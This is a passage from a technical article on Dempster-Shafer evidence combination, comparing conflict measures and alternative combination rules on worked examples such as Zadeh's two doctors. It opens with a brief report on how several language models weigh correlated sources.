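Counting only the first report gives an exact result when the sources are copies of each other, but at a correlation of 0.3 it does worse than treating the sources as independent. The majority rule also counts agreeing sources only once, but it is much more accurate because it makes better use of sources that disagree. Shao and colleagues did not test Denœux's cautious rule, but they list it among the rules to examine next.

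Six models then answered the 2,976 problems. Without any instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol on all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted the copies, giving three of them the weight of 2.91 independent reports. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, gave them the weight of 5.51 and 3.38. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability, and at the two middle levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single one.

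The researchers then told the models to use only the first report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly, and their error with independent reports rose by 0.044, about the full increase the rule causes. Haiku's error rose by 0.030 with independent reports and fell by 0.030 with copies. Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems with independent reports, yet its error on them fell by 0.014 because its original answers were so far off. How closely a model follows the rule is therefore a poor predictor of whether the rule helps.

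A different note was safer. It said that copies add nothing and that other reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and it warned against counting too much or too little. In the four closed models, this note never raised the average error by more than 0.0002, although Haiku gained much more from the stricter instruction when the reports were copies.

These results come from unusually clear problems, and real documents seldom state how strongly their errors are correlated. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, the researchers replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld the related parameters. Opus and Sol had both come within 0.001 of the exact answer on all 998 before this change, but afterwards Opus did so on 319 and Sol on 435. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the exact answer depended on information the models no longer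 had. A human analyst would face the same difficulty.

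## Measuring conflict and finding its cause

Some faults in the sources show up only when their reports disagree, so checking the sources in advance will not catch every fault. Analysts usually measure disagreement by K, the sum of the mass products that Dempster's rule discards. But K can be high when the sources agree and zero when they favour different answers. Researchers have proposed many replacements, though none can identify the cause of a conflict from the masses alone.

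### What K measures

K is the probability that two sets do not overlap when one is drawn at random from each source, with the masses as probabilities. K can be high even when the sources agree. If two mechanics each spread their mass evenly over five possible faults, the draws match with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, so K = 0.8, although their opinions are identical and Dempster's rule returns the same even spread. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, trace this problem to work by Almond in 1995 and Liu in 2006.

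Shafer's book uses a logarithm of K, the weight of conflict:

weight of conflict = −ln(1 − K)

For Zadeh's doctors this is −ln(0.0001), or about 9.2, and for the two mechanics it is about 1.6. The logarithm makes the weights additive, so if a third source joins the first two, the weights from the two steps sum to the weight for all three. This is convenient for sorting many reports into groups, and *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory* starts from the weight to do this. But the weight rises whenever K does, so it also indicates conflict between the two mechanics, whose reports are identical.

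### Distance and Liu's two-part test

One alternative is to measure how far apart the two mass functions are. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, prefers a distance that Jousselme, Grenier and Bossé published in 2001:

d(m₁, m₂) = √( ½ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ D (m₁ − m₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are lists of the masses each source assigns to every set. D is a table whose entry for two sets A and B is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of answers they share divided by the number in either. When the sources put mass on different sets, the distance therefore increases less if those sets are similar than if they have nothing in common.

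The mechanics hold identical opinions, so the distance between them is 0. Zadeh's doctors differ by 0.99 on both meningitis and concussion. These diagnoses do not overlap, so the distance between the doctors is √(½ × (0.9801 + 0.9801)) = 0.99.

The distance overstates conflict when one source is ignorant. If one mechanic is certain that the motor has failed and another has no idea which of three parts is at fault, they don't contradict each other and K = 0, but the distance between them is √(1 − 1/3) = 0.816. Counting the wiring as two parts, plug and cable, raises the distance to √(1 − 1/4) = 0.866, although neither mechanic has changed their mind.

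Liu's test uses K and the largest difference, over all sets, between the sources' pignistic probabilities, which come from splitting each set's mass equally among its members. Two sources conflict only if both numbers exceed a chosen tolerance. The identical mechanics do not conflict because the difference is 0, and the certain and ignorant mechanics do not conflict because K is 0. Zadeh's doctors do conflict, with a K of 0.9999 and a difference of 0.99.

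This is a useful filter, but it still doesn't separate disagreement between two sources from indecision within each one. Daniel objects in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount* that putting two inadequate measures together does not capture what conflict is.

### Conflict inside a source

A mechanic who spreads mass evenly over five faults is already divided. Whichever fault is the real one, 0.8 of the mass supports something else. Daniel (2009), in *New Approach to Conflicts within and between Belief Functions*, separated this internal conflict from the conflict between sources. His later formula for the internal part is:

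internal conflict = 1 − the highest plausibility of any single answer

To measure the conflict between two sources, Daniel first rescales each source's plausibilities for the single answers so that they sum to 1. On a frame of n answers, the sources oppose each other over an answer if one gives it more than 1/n and the other gives it less. The conflict is half the sum of their differences on those answers, or K if K is smaller. Zadeh's doctors oppose each other over meningitis and concussion, so their conflict is ½ × (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.99.

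| Measure | Identical mechanics, five faults | Zadeh's doctors | One certain mechanic, one ignorant, three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.8 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| weight of conflict | 1.61 | 9.21 | 0 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0 | 0.99 | 0.816 |
| Liu's two numbers | 0.8 and 0 | 0.9999 and 0.99 | 0 and 0.667 |
| Daniel, inside each source | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Daniel, between the sources | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

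Daniel's split gives the most sensible results in all three cases, but its cut-off at 1/n can make the measured conflict between sources jump. Suppose there are two possible answers and one source assigns 0.99 to the first. If the other source assigns 0.51 to that answer, both favour it and the conflict between them is 0, but lowering the 0.51 to 0.49 raises the conflict to 0.5.

Sources can also disagree when K is 0. Adapting an example from Daniel and Kratochvíl, suppose one mechanic puts a mass of 0.6 on {motor, seal} and 0.4 on {motor, wiring}, while a second puts all the mass on {seal, wiring}. Each of the first mechanic's sets overlaps the second's, so K = 0. Yet the first mechanic considers the motor the most plausible fault, and the second rules it out. If a third, independent mechanic repeats the first one's opinion, K for all three rises to 0.48. Daniel and Kratochvíl call this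 a hidden conflict. The first two reports can still both be true, so the conflict is not a reason to refuse to combine them.

### What a measure should satisfy

Destercke and Burger tried to settle the matter by working out which properties any measure of conflict should have, in *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions* (2013). Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, restate the properties for independent sources:

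- The conflict is 0 exactly when the sources do not conflict at all, and 1 exactly when no set of one overlaps any set of the other.
- Swapping the sources changes nothing.
- Making a source less precise never increases the conflict.
- An ignorant source adds no conflict to whatever inconsistency the other source already has.
- Dividing the answers more finely changes nothing.

Jousselme's distance lacks the third and fifth properties, as the example of the ignorant mechanic shows. K has all five if "do not conflict at all" means that every set of one source overlaps every set of the other. A stricter definition requires all the sets of both sources to share at least one answer. The measure based on this definition combines the masses without normalization and subtracts the highest plausibility of a single answer from 1. It gives 0.9999 for Zadeh's doctors and 0.96 for the identical mechanics,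 which is higher than K for the mechanics. The five properties do not require identical sources to have zero conflict.

Martin does require that. His measure multiplies Jousselme's distance by 1 minus a degree of inclusion. In its lenient version, this degree is the share of one source's sets that fit inside some set of the other, using whichever source has the larger share. The identical mechanics get 0, but Zadeh's doctors get only 0.495, because the tumour counts as half of each doctor's sets despite having a mass of 0.01. If each doctor moves 0.01 to the other's diagnosis, every set has a match and the measured conflict falls to 0, which is hard to defend when the doctors still put 0.98 on different diseases. A stricter version, which compares every pair of sets, gives about 0.65 in this case. Martin acknowledges that the field has no consensus on a measure.

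There is still none in 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, go the opposite way from Daniel and deliberately merge conflict with vagueness in one number. They first calculate an association between two mass functions, adding up over all pairs of overlapping sets:

k(m₁, m₂) = Σ [m₁(A) / |A|] × [m₂(B) / |B|] × 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

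The similarity is k(m₁, m₂) / [1 − k(m₁, m₂) + k(m₁, m₁) × k(m₂, m₂)], and the "chaos-conflict" is 1 minus the similarity. For the identical mechanics, every k is 0.2, so the chaos-conflict is 1 − 0.2 / 0.84 = 0.76. For Zadeh's doctors, it is 0.99995.

Li and colleagues intend identical but undecided sources to get a high value, because such agreement does little to help anyone make a decision. But the formula also gives 0.877 for two mechanics who know nothing about which of three parts has failed, and ignorance alone should not set off an alarm. They say that dividing the answers more finely doesn't affect the measure, but their proof covers only sets without mass. Splitting the wiring into two answers raises the mechanics' value from 0.877 to 0.934.

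### Four causes of high conflict

Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, argues that the analyst must describe the reason for a conflict as well as its size. Suppose one mechanic assigns 0.9 to the motor, another assigns 0.9 to the wiring, and both assign the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame. The conflict K is 0.81, and it has at least four possible explanations.

Conflict can arise because one source is wrong. With several sources, a common sign of this is that one disagrees with the rest and the conflict drops when the analyst leaves it out. Klein and Colot, in *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis*, look for such sources by treating the conflict as a function of the discounts applied to the sources. However, the source that disagrees may be the best informed. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*, give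 an example in which several sensors miss a target behind an obstacle, but one in a different position sees it clearly. The analyst should therefore check the source's equipment or record, and discount the source if the check finds a fault.

Martin proposes estimating a source's reliability from its distance d to the others, for instance as √(1 − d²). With only two sources, this distance is the same for both. Zadeh's doctors therefore each get a reliability of 0.14, which weakens both opinions without indicating who made the mistake.

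The frame may also lack the true answer. The sign is that both reports hold up when checked and an unlisted answer would explain both. For example, a blocked inlet might have overheated the motor and tripped a breaker, so one mechanic found a hot motor and the other a dead circuit. The remedy is to add the missing answer and reconsider how each finding bears on it.

A third possibility is that the mechanics looked at different pumps. Disagreements of this kind tend to arise when reports differ in time, place or wording. Daniel imagines people trying to establish the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910 from a postcard that mentions rain near the castle and a photograph that shows strong shadows. Both could be accurate if the sun came out later. The remedy is to group the reports by event and combine only those in the same group.

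Schubert's *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory* sorts reports into groups when they do not specify which event they concern. *On Nonspecific Evidence* describes the principle that conflict within a group counts as evidence against that grouping. Low conflict cannot be the only criterion, because giving each report its own group removes all conflict. Schubert therefore also estimates how many events there were. Wording can also create false conflict when a program treats two names for the same answer as different answers. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, avoids this by merging equivalent answers before combining the evidence.

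Finally, the masses may express more certainty than the evidence supports. Typical signs are zeros with no physical or logical reason, strong support based on only a few observations, and a result that changes greatly when a little mass moves to the whole frame. Daniel suggests that Zadeh's doctors might be good doctors whose opinions someone turned into the wrong numbers. Moving about a tenth of each doctor's mass to the whole frame makes the tumour very unlikely, even though K stays above 0.8. The remedy is to derive the masses again from the findings.

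Every measure above takes only the two mass functions as input, so it gives the same value whichever explanation is true. For the two mechanics, the explanations lead to quite different conclusions:

| Explanation | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the second mechanic's meter was broken | discount the second report completely | motor 0.9 |
| the frame omits a fault that fits both findings | add "other" to both sets | other 0.81 |
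| they inspected different pumps | keep the reports apart | motor 0.9 in one pump, wiring 0.9 in the other |
| both findings justify only 0.5 | correct the masses and combine | motor 0.333, wiring 0.333 |

More than one explanation may apply. Only information about the mechanics, the pumps and the findings can decide between them.

### How much conflict is too much

A fixed limit on K, such as "do not combine above 0.7", is hard to justify because K depends on the number of sources even when they all agree. In the next table, every source puts 0.9 on the motor and 0.1 on the wiring.

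| Number of agreeing sources | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.995 |

Lefèvre and Elouedi point out that this drift towards 1 makes K useless as an alarm when there are many sources. The size of the frame also matters. In *On cardinalities of different degrees of Belief functions conjunctive conflictness*, Daniel and Kratochvíl examined frames of two to six answers and found that pairs of belief functions without conflict become extremely rare as the frame grows. A limit on K that suits two sources and three answers will therefore be wrong for ten sources and six answers.

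The choice of measure can also determine whether reports count as conflicting. Pichon and colleagues consider a ship that may be heading for any of four Italian ports. A human operator and a program that analyses the ship's route each report on its destination. K is 0 for these two reports, but the strictest measure in Pichon and colleagues' family gives 0.39. They note that an analyst following a rule based on the strict measure might not combine the reports at all.

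A limit on K is easier to justify when past cases support it. Suppose a workshop has records of many pairs of inspections, and K exceeded 0.6 in 5 per cent of the pairs where later repairs showed that nothing had gone wrong. An alarm at 0.6 then has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, as long as the number of sources and the frame stay the same. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what an extra inspection costs and how much damage a missed fault would do.

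Even a well-chosen alarm is only a reason to investigate. If something has gone wrong in 2 per cent of all pairs, and the alarm goes off for 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, then 1.6 per cent of all pairs are true alarms and 4.9 per cent are false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms point to a real problem.

Combining the reports can also be unsafe when K is low. Daniel warns that when the sources are only partly independent or reliable, the results of Dempster's rule are only partly justified, even with no conflict. For instance, two mechanics who read the same faulty gauge will agree, so K will be low even though they share an error.

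## Choosing a combination rule

If two reports still disagree after an analyst has checked the sources and looked for the cause of the conflict, the analyst must decide what to do with the mass products whose sets do not overlap. Dempster's rule drops them and rescales the rest. Other rules assign them to some set, and the choice of set amounts to an assumption about the sources.

Most of the rules begin in the same way, by multiplying masses and giving each product to the overlap of the two sets. Write m∩(A) for the total that a set A receives in this step. The conflict K is then the amount that has nowhere to go, and a general formula covers what happens to it:

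m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) · K, where the weights w(A) sum to 1

Dempster's rule is the case in which w(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − K), so a set's share of the conflict is proportional to the mass it already has. Smarandache and Dezert, in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, credit the general formula to Inagaki and to Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe, who proposed it about ten years later. They also point out that it allows infinitely many rules, since any weights that sum to 1 will do. It is therefore easy to write down a new rule but hard to justify its weights.

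### Setting the conflict aside

Smets gives all the conflict to the empty set:

m(A) = m∩(A) for every non-empty A, and m(∅) = K

For Zadeh's original doctors, this puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets assumes that both sources are reliable but that the world is open, so mass on the empty set supports an answer that nobody listed. Dempster's rule gives the same numbers if the analyst adds "other" to the frame and to every set that has mass, as in the earlier example of two mechanics. "Other" then gets 0.9999 and {tumour, other} gets 0.0001. This is sensible if a fourth disease could explain what both doctors saw, but if one of them misread a scan, the hospital would end up looking for a disease that doesn't exist.

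Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2008) object in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* that Smets's rule only postpones the problem. To calculate pignistic probabilities, the user has to divide by 1 − m(∅), the normalization that Smets left out. For Zadeh's doctors, this division makes the tumour certain again. The conflict mass of 0.9999 stays visible until then, which is an advantage over Dempster's rule, but anyone who uses Dempster's rule and records K has the same information.

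Yager's rule gives the conflict to the whole frame:

m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + K, and m(A) = m∩(A) for every other non-empty A

Yager's rule treats the frame as complete and the conflicting part of the evidence as uninformative, so it assigns 0.9999 to the whole frame and 0.0001 to the tumour. This discards the doctors' agreement, because both nearly ruled out a tumour and its plausibility is now 1. The tumour is also still the best-supported disease, though only just, because its belief is 0.0001 and the other two diseases have a belief of 0.

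### Trusting at least one source

The disjunctive rule, which Dubois and Prade proposed in 1986, gives each product to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∪ C = A

The disjunctive rule assumes that at least one source is reliable, but not which one. For Zadeh's doctors, it assigns a mass of 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 each to "meningitis or tumour" and "concussion or tumour", and 0.0001 to the tumour alone. Haenni's network model, which requires only that one of the doctors be right, gives the same masses. The disjunctive rule can therefore be seen as Dempster's rule applied to a different description of the doctors.

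Dubois and Prade also proposed a hybrid, and this is what most authors mean by their name. It uses the overlap when there is one and the union when there isn't:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∪ C = A and B ∩ C = ∅

The hybrid and disjunctive rules agree on Zadeh's example because every set there is a single disease, and two single diseases are either identical or incompatible. The rules differ when two sets overlap without being the same. Suppose one mechanic puts 0.9 on the motor, another puts 0.9 on {motor, seal}, and both put 0.1 on the whole frame. These sources don't conflict, so the hybrid rule gives the motor a belief of 0.9, as Dempster's rule does. The disjunctive rule puts 0.81 on {motor, seal} and 0.19 on the whole frame, so the belief in the motor alone is 0.

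The hybrid keeps much more of the information, but it rests on the odd assumption that two sources are reliable unless their sets are disjoint. A mechanic who is guessing can easily name a set that overlaps a colleague's. If the analyst believes that one source may be worthless, that doubt applies to the compatible products as well.

Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, make the switch gradual by mixing the two operations. The disjunctive result gets a weight of K / (1 − K + K²) and the masses m∩ get a weight of (1 − K) / (1 − K + K²), so at K = 0.9999 the mixture is almost purely disjunctive. But the method relies on K as a sign of unreliability, and K can be high even when sources agree. The two mechanics who spread their mass evenly over the same five faults have identical opinions, yet K is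 0.8 and the mixture puts 0.76 of the mass on pairs of faults.

### Splitting the difference

Catherine Murphy's rule, from 2000, averages the reports before combining anything:

m̄(A) = [m₁(A) + m₂(A)] / 2

Murphy then uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times for n sources. Smarandache and Dezert describe only the averaging step under Murphy's name, which often causes confusion. For Zadeh's two doctors, the average is 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. Combining it with itself once, by squaring these numbers and rescaling, gives about 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002.

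Averaging removes each doctor's veto, since a disease that one doctor scored at 0 still has a positive average. Averaging makes sense if the analyst regards the opinions as interchangeable guesses, one of which is right. The second step is harder to justify because it treats the average as if two independent doctors had each reported it, when neither did.

The fifth proportional conflict redistribution rule, or PCR5, deals with each conflicting product separately. It returns the product to the two sets that caused it, in proportion to the masses they had:

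m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ [ m₁(A)² · m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² · m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B)) ], over all B with A ∩ B = ∅

Terms with a denominator of zero drop out. For Zadeh's doctors, the largest product is 0.9801, from masses of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.99 for concussion. The masses are equal, so each disease gets half, or 0.49005. The product for meningitis and tumour is 0.0099, from masses of 0.99 and 0.01, so meningitis gets 0.009801 and the tumour gets 0.000099. The split between concussion and tumour is the same. The totals are 0.49985 each for meningitis and concussion, and 0.0003 for the tumour.

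Florea and colleagues compare PCR5 to taking the average. The comparison is fair for meningitis and concussion, but not for the tumour. Both doctors gave the tumour 0.01, the only number they agreed on, so the average is also 0.01, but PCR5 returns about a thirtieth of that.

Florea and colleagues favor PCR5 because it divides a conflict only among the sets involved in it. Suppose one source puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on the whole frame {A, B}, while another puts 0.3 on B and 0.7 on the frame. The conflict is 0.18. PCR5 gives 0.12 of it to A and 0.06 to B, and keeps the frame at 0.28. Dempster's rule raises the frame to 0.341, which Florea and colleagues consider inexact because the frame does not conflict with any set.

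The randomly coded message suggests why the mass on ignorance should rise after a disagreement. When the receiver rules out an impossible pair of codes, every remaining pair becomes more probable, including the pair in which both messages carry no information. PCR5 doesn't make this adjustment, so it leaves less mass on ignorance after a disagreement than Dempster's rule does.

### The results side by side

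This table lists the masses each rule produces for Zadeh's original example, in which each doctor assigns 0.99 to a preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to the tumour.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Larger sets | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | whole frame 0.9999 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | meningitis or concussion 0.9801; each other pair 0.0099 | 0 |
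| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | meningitis or concussion 0.9801; each other pair 0.0099 | 0 |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

Of the alternatives, only Smets's rule makes the tumour certain, and only after normalization. The alternatives are also much less sensitive than Dempster's rule to small changes in the doctors' opinions. If each doctor moves 0.01 to the other's diagnosis, belief in the tumour falls from 1 to 0.005 under Dempster's rule. It rises from 0.0003 to 0.0004 under PCR5 and stays at 0.0001 under Yager's rule. Since few doctors can tell a probability of 0 from one of 0.0001, this lower sensitivity is a practical advantage, probably the best one the alternatives have.

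The table can't show which answer is right. When two doctors disagree, it is defensible to split belief evenly between two diseases, commit strongly to one of them, or admit ignorance, depending on what one believes about the doctors.

### A third doctor

Evidence often arrives one piece at a time. Dempster's rule, Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule give the same result regardless of the order in which the pieces are combined. With the other rules, the order can change the result substantially.

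Suppose a third doctor agrees with the first, giving meningitis 0.99 and the tumour 0.01. If an analyst using Yager's rule adds this opinion last, combining the first two opinions has already put a mass of 0.9999 on the whole frame, which is almost total ignorance. The third opinion then determines almost all of the result, and meningitis gets 0.9999 × 0.99, or about 0.99.

If the third doctor's report arrives before the dissenter's, Yager's rule first combines the two reports that agree, giving meningitis 0.9801, the tumour 0.0001 and the whole frame 0.0198. The dissenter's report conflicts with nearly all of this, and the rule moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame, which ends with 0.9802. Concussion gets 0.0196. Meningitis gets 0, although two of the three doctors favoured it.

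| Rule | Third doctor last | Third doctor before the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Yager | meningitis 0.990, tumour 0.010 | whole frame 0.980, concussion 0.020 |
| Dubois and Prade | meningitis 0.980, whole frame 0.020 | meningitis or concussion 0.970, whole frame 0.020, meningitis or tumour 0.010 |
| PCR5 | meningitis 0.829, concussion 0.171 | meningitis 0.507, concussion 0.493 |

In all three rows, the latest report has too much influence. A hospital could reach different conclusions from the same three opinions, depending on which doctor reported last.

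Other researchers had presented Kenn's rule, a new combination rule applied to breast cancer therapy, as order-independent. In a technical note, *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, Dezert and Tchamova (2023) prove with a counterexample that it isn't, so its results depend on the arbitrary order in which those researchers combined the evidence. Dezert also co-invented PCR5, which has the same weakness when users apply it one report at a time.

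The usual remedy is to keep every report and combine them all at once. For Yager's rule, this means multiplying all the masses first and moving the conflict only at the end. A rule that allows this is called "quasi-associative". The order no longer matters, but K grows with the number of agreeing sources, which becomes a problem. If every mechanic gives the motor 0.9 and the wiring 0.1, Yager's rule leaves 0.65 on the whole frame for ten mechanics and 0.995 for fifty, which is close to complete ignorance about a fault that all fifty consider very likely. Smets's rule puts the same amounts on the empty set.

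PCR5 needs a further change for three or more sources. In the product where the two agreeing doctors name meningitis and the dissenter names concussion, PCR5 multiplies the two masses on meningitis. It therefore compares 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 with 0.99 and divides the product almost evenly, so the second doctor's agreement does not increase meningitis's share. A variant called PCR6, from Martin and Osswald, adds the masses instead, so it compares 1.98 with 0.99 and gives meningitis two thirds of the product. Over all the products, PCR5 gives meningitis 0.502 and PCR6 gives it 0.667, which makes PCR6 clearly the better rule here.

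When a third doctor also favours meningitis, Murphy's rule averages all three opinions and gives meningitis 0.889 and concussion 0.111. The disjunctive rule puts 0.970 on "meningitis or concussion" and cannot separate the two however many doctors favour meningitis, because it combines opinions by taking unions, which can only grow. Dempster's rule still gives the tumour 1, but if each doctor moves 0.01 to the diagnosis they had ruled out, it gives meningitis 0.990, the strongest response to the majority among these rules. Multiplying evidence should have this effect when the sources are independent, but the result is too strong if the two doctors who agree trained together or read the same scan.

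### Repeated reports and ignorant sources

The next table starts from a report that assigns mass 0.6 to A and 0.4 to the whole frame. One column shows the result of counting the report twice by mistake. Another shows the result of combining it once with a source that provides no information.

| Rule | Same result in any order, one report at a time | Belief in A, report entered twice | Belief in A, ignorant source added |
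|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | yes | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Smets | yes | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Yager | no | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Dubois and Prade | no | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Disjunctive | yes | 0.36 | 0 |
| Murphy | no | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| PCR5 | no | 0.84 | 0.6 |

None of these rules handles repeated evidence correctly. Five of the alternatives overcount it just as Dempster's rule does, because the rules differ only in how they handle conflict, and two copies of this report don't conflict. Averaging without Murphy's second step would leave the belief at 0.6. The disjunctive rule lowers it from 0.6 to 0.36, because it allows for the possibility that only the copy with no information is reliable.

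Denœux's cautious rule returns 0.6 here, and Denœux also proposes a counterpart for overlapping sources of which at least one is reliable. This counterpart, the bold rule, needs some mass on the empty set in every report, which ordinary reports don't have. The four rules form a neat scheme, which Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, set out in a table much like this one:

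| | All sources reliable | At least one source reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct evidence | Smets's rule | disjunctive rule |
| Overlapping evidence | cautious rule | bold rule |

Adding a source with no information should not change the result, and under most of the rules it doesn't. Murphy's rule, however, averages the evidence, so such a source lowers the belief in A from 0.6 to 0.51. The disjunctive rule lowers it to zero, because if the only reliable source might be the one with no information, nothing follows about A. This logic is correct, but it means that analysts using the disjunctive rule should never include a source merely for completeness.

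The rules also differ in whether new evidence can correct an earlier mistake. Smets's rule can't move mass off the empty set, because the empty set overlaps nothing. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, later reports can raise the empty set's mass of 0.9999 but can't lower it. As the earlier examples showed, Dempster's rule can't restore an answer that one source has excluded. Yager's rule and PCR5 can, but their results depend on the order in which the sources are combined.

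### The cost of computing

Combining reports one at a time takes little computation on a small frame. A frame with three possible answers has only seven non-empty sets, so if ten sources each put mass on three sets, an analyst using Dempster's rule needs fewer than 200 multiplications altogether. Combining all the reports at once under PCR6 avoids order-dependence but can take far more computation. Ten such reports require going through 3¹⁰ = 59,049 products, and twenty require about 3.5 billion.

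*The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) explains a shortcut for computing Smets's rule. The combined value of q(A), the total mass on sets that contain all of A, is the product of the two sources' values, and the masses can be recovered at the end. Dempster's rule and the all-at-once version of Yager's rule can use the same shortcut because they differ from Smets's rule only in the last step. PCR6 can't use it because its result depends on which masses produced each conflicting product.

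Dezert and Smarandache also developed a theory that allows the answers on the frame to overlap, so that "meningitis and concussion" is a separate possibility. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* lists how many combinations this creates. Three answers give 19 combinations, four give 167 and five give 7,580, compared with 8, 16 and 32 ordinary sets. Six answers give 7,828,353. Dezert and Smarandache argue that most applications put mass on only a few of these combinations, and that a program need not store the rest. This is true of the inputs, but the number of sets with mass tends to grow as reports accumulate.

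### Whether the rule needed repair

Haenni's 2002 comment *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* responded to a general formula that Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe had published in the same journal. Haenni noted that the result of their operator depends on the order of combination, and argued that Dempster's rule did not need repair. As Denœux summarizes the argument, the trouble usually comes from an incorrect or incomplete model of the problem, and Dempster's rule often gives reasonable results when people apply it properly. If an analyst thinks a doctor may be wrong, that doubt belongs in the masses or in the model.

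Two of the alternatives support Haenni's argument. Smets's rule is Dempster's rule with "other" added to every set, and the disjunctive rule is Dempster's rule with a condition that at least one source is right. With either, the analyst could have stated the assumption openly and kept the original rule. PCR5 and Murphy's rule are instead based on ways of sharing out numbers, without a comparable account of how the sources behave.

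There are also formal arguments for multiplying the masses. Pichon and Denœux report that several earlier authors proved the version without normalization to be the only rule with certain properties, though those authors loosely called it "Dempster's rule". The proofs justify multiplying the masses and assigning each product to the overlap of the two sets, but they don't settle what to do with K.

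Pichon and Denœux also give a proof. They break each mass function into simple pieces, as the cautious rule does, each with a weight for one set. They show that Smets's rule is the least committed of the rules that combine two sources' weights set by set and leave a report unchanged when the other source is ignorant. Multiplying the weights, as Smets's rule does, therefore follows from caution together with this treatment of ignorance. The cautious rule is excluded because an ignorant source can change its result.

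The proof applies only when each report leaves some mass on the whole frame, and neither of the reports from Zadeh's doctors does. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore has to discount these reports at least slightly first, and a discount of one per cent was already enough to make the tumour unlikely. Pichon and Denœux also accept that rules with weaker foundations may be useful for problems such as combining classifiers.

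The inventors of alternative rules have answered Haenni. Florea and colleagues complain that defenders of Dempster's rule get around Zadeh's problem by changing the problem. They also argue that the information needed for a better model is often missing. Nobody can measure how reliable an expert is on a kind of problem that has never occurred before, and a real-time military system can't know in advance whether its sensors will conflict. Florea and colleagues therefore recommend using an alternative rule from the start.

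Missing information about reliability is a problem for the alternatives too. Yager's rule treats conflicting evidence as worthless, and Dubois and Prade's hybrid rule treats one of the sources as right. An engineer who installs either rule is still judging reliability without any records, and that judgement is less visible than a discount would be. The need to decide in advance how to handle conflict is a better argument for the alternatives, because if nobody will be there to examine a conflict, a rule that fails mildly may be preferable to one that occasionally produces a certainty no source supports.

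In *Reply to the Comments of R. Haenni*, Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe (2002) concede that their operator loses order-independence. They agree that discounting can repair a counterintuitive result, but question how the discounts would be chosen. Their method assigns weights to sets, while discounting uses one number for each source, and they show that a choice of discounts can be translated into a choice of weights. Both methods need extra information, but on a frame of five answers their formula has 32 weights to set, while discounting two sources takes only two numbers. Setting the weights may be manageable with plenty of training data, but discounting is more practical when there are only two doctors and one patient.

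Lefevre and colleagues' remaining disagreement with Haenni is about what a belief function means. Haenni assigns probabilities to assumptions such as "this source is reliable" and derives beliefs from them. Lefevre and colleagues adopt Smets's interpretation, in which a belief function need not rest on such probabilities and it can be meaningless to ask how likely the assumptions are. They compare the two theories to water and electricity, which obey similar equations but are different things. Haenni's remodelling therefore doesn't persuade them. Their objection is weaker when the reliabilities have a plain meaning, as with a communication link that fails one time in ten.

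Haenni's argument is stronger when the analyst knows enough to build a model. When the analyst knows very little, both sides are guessing, but a guess stated as an explicit assumption is easier to criticise and change.

### A recent approach

Researchers are still proposing rules in 2026, and most are variations on the ones above. Zhou and colleagues instead convert each mass function into a separate number between 0 and 1 for every set, combine the numbers set by set, and convert the results back into masses. The user chooses how to combine the numbers, such as by taking the smaller one, taking the larger one or multiplying them. As long as the same operation is used throughout, the order of the reports doesn't matter. If the operation takes the smaller or the larger number, repeating a report also has no effect, even when the report leaves no mass on the whole frame, in which case the cautious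 rule would need a discount first.

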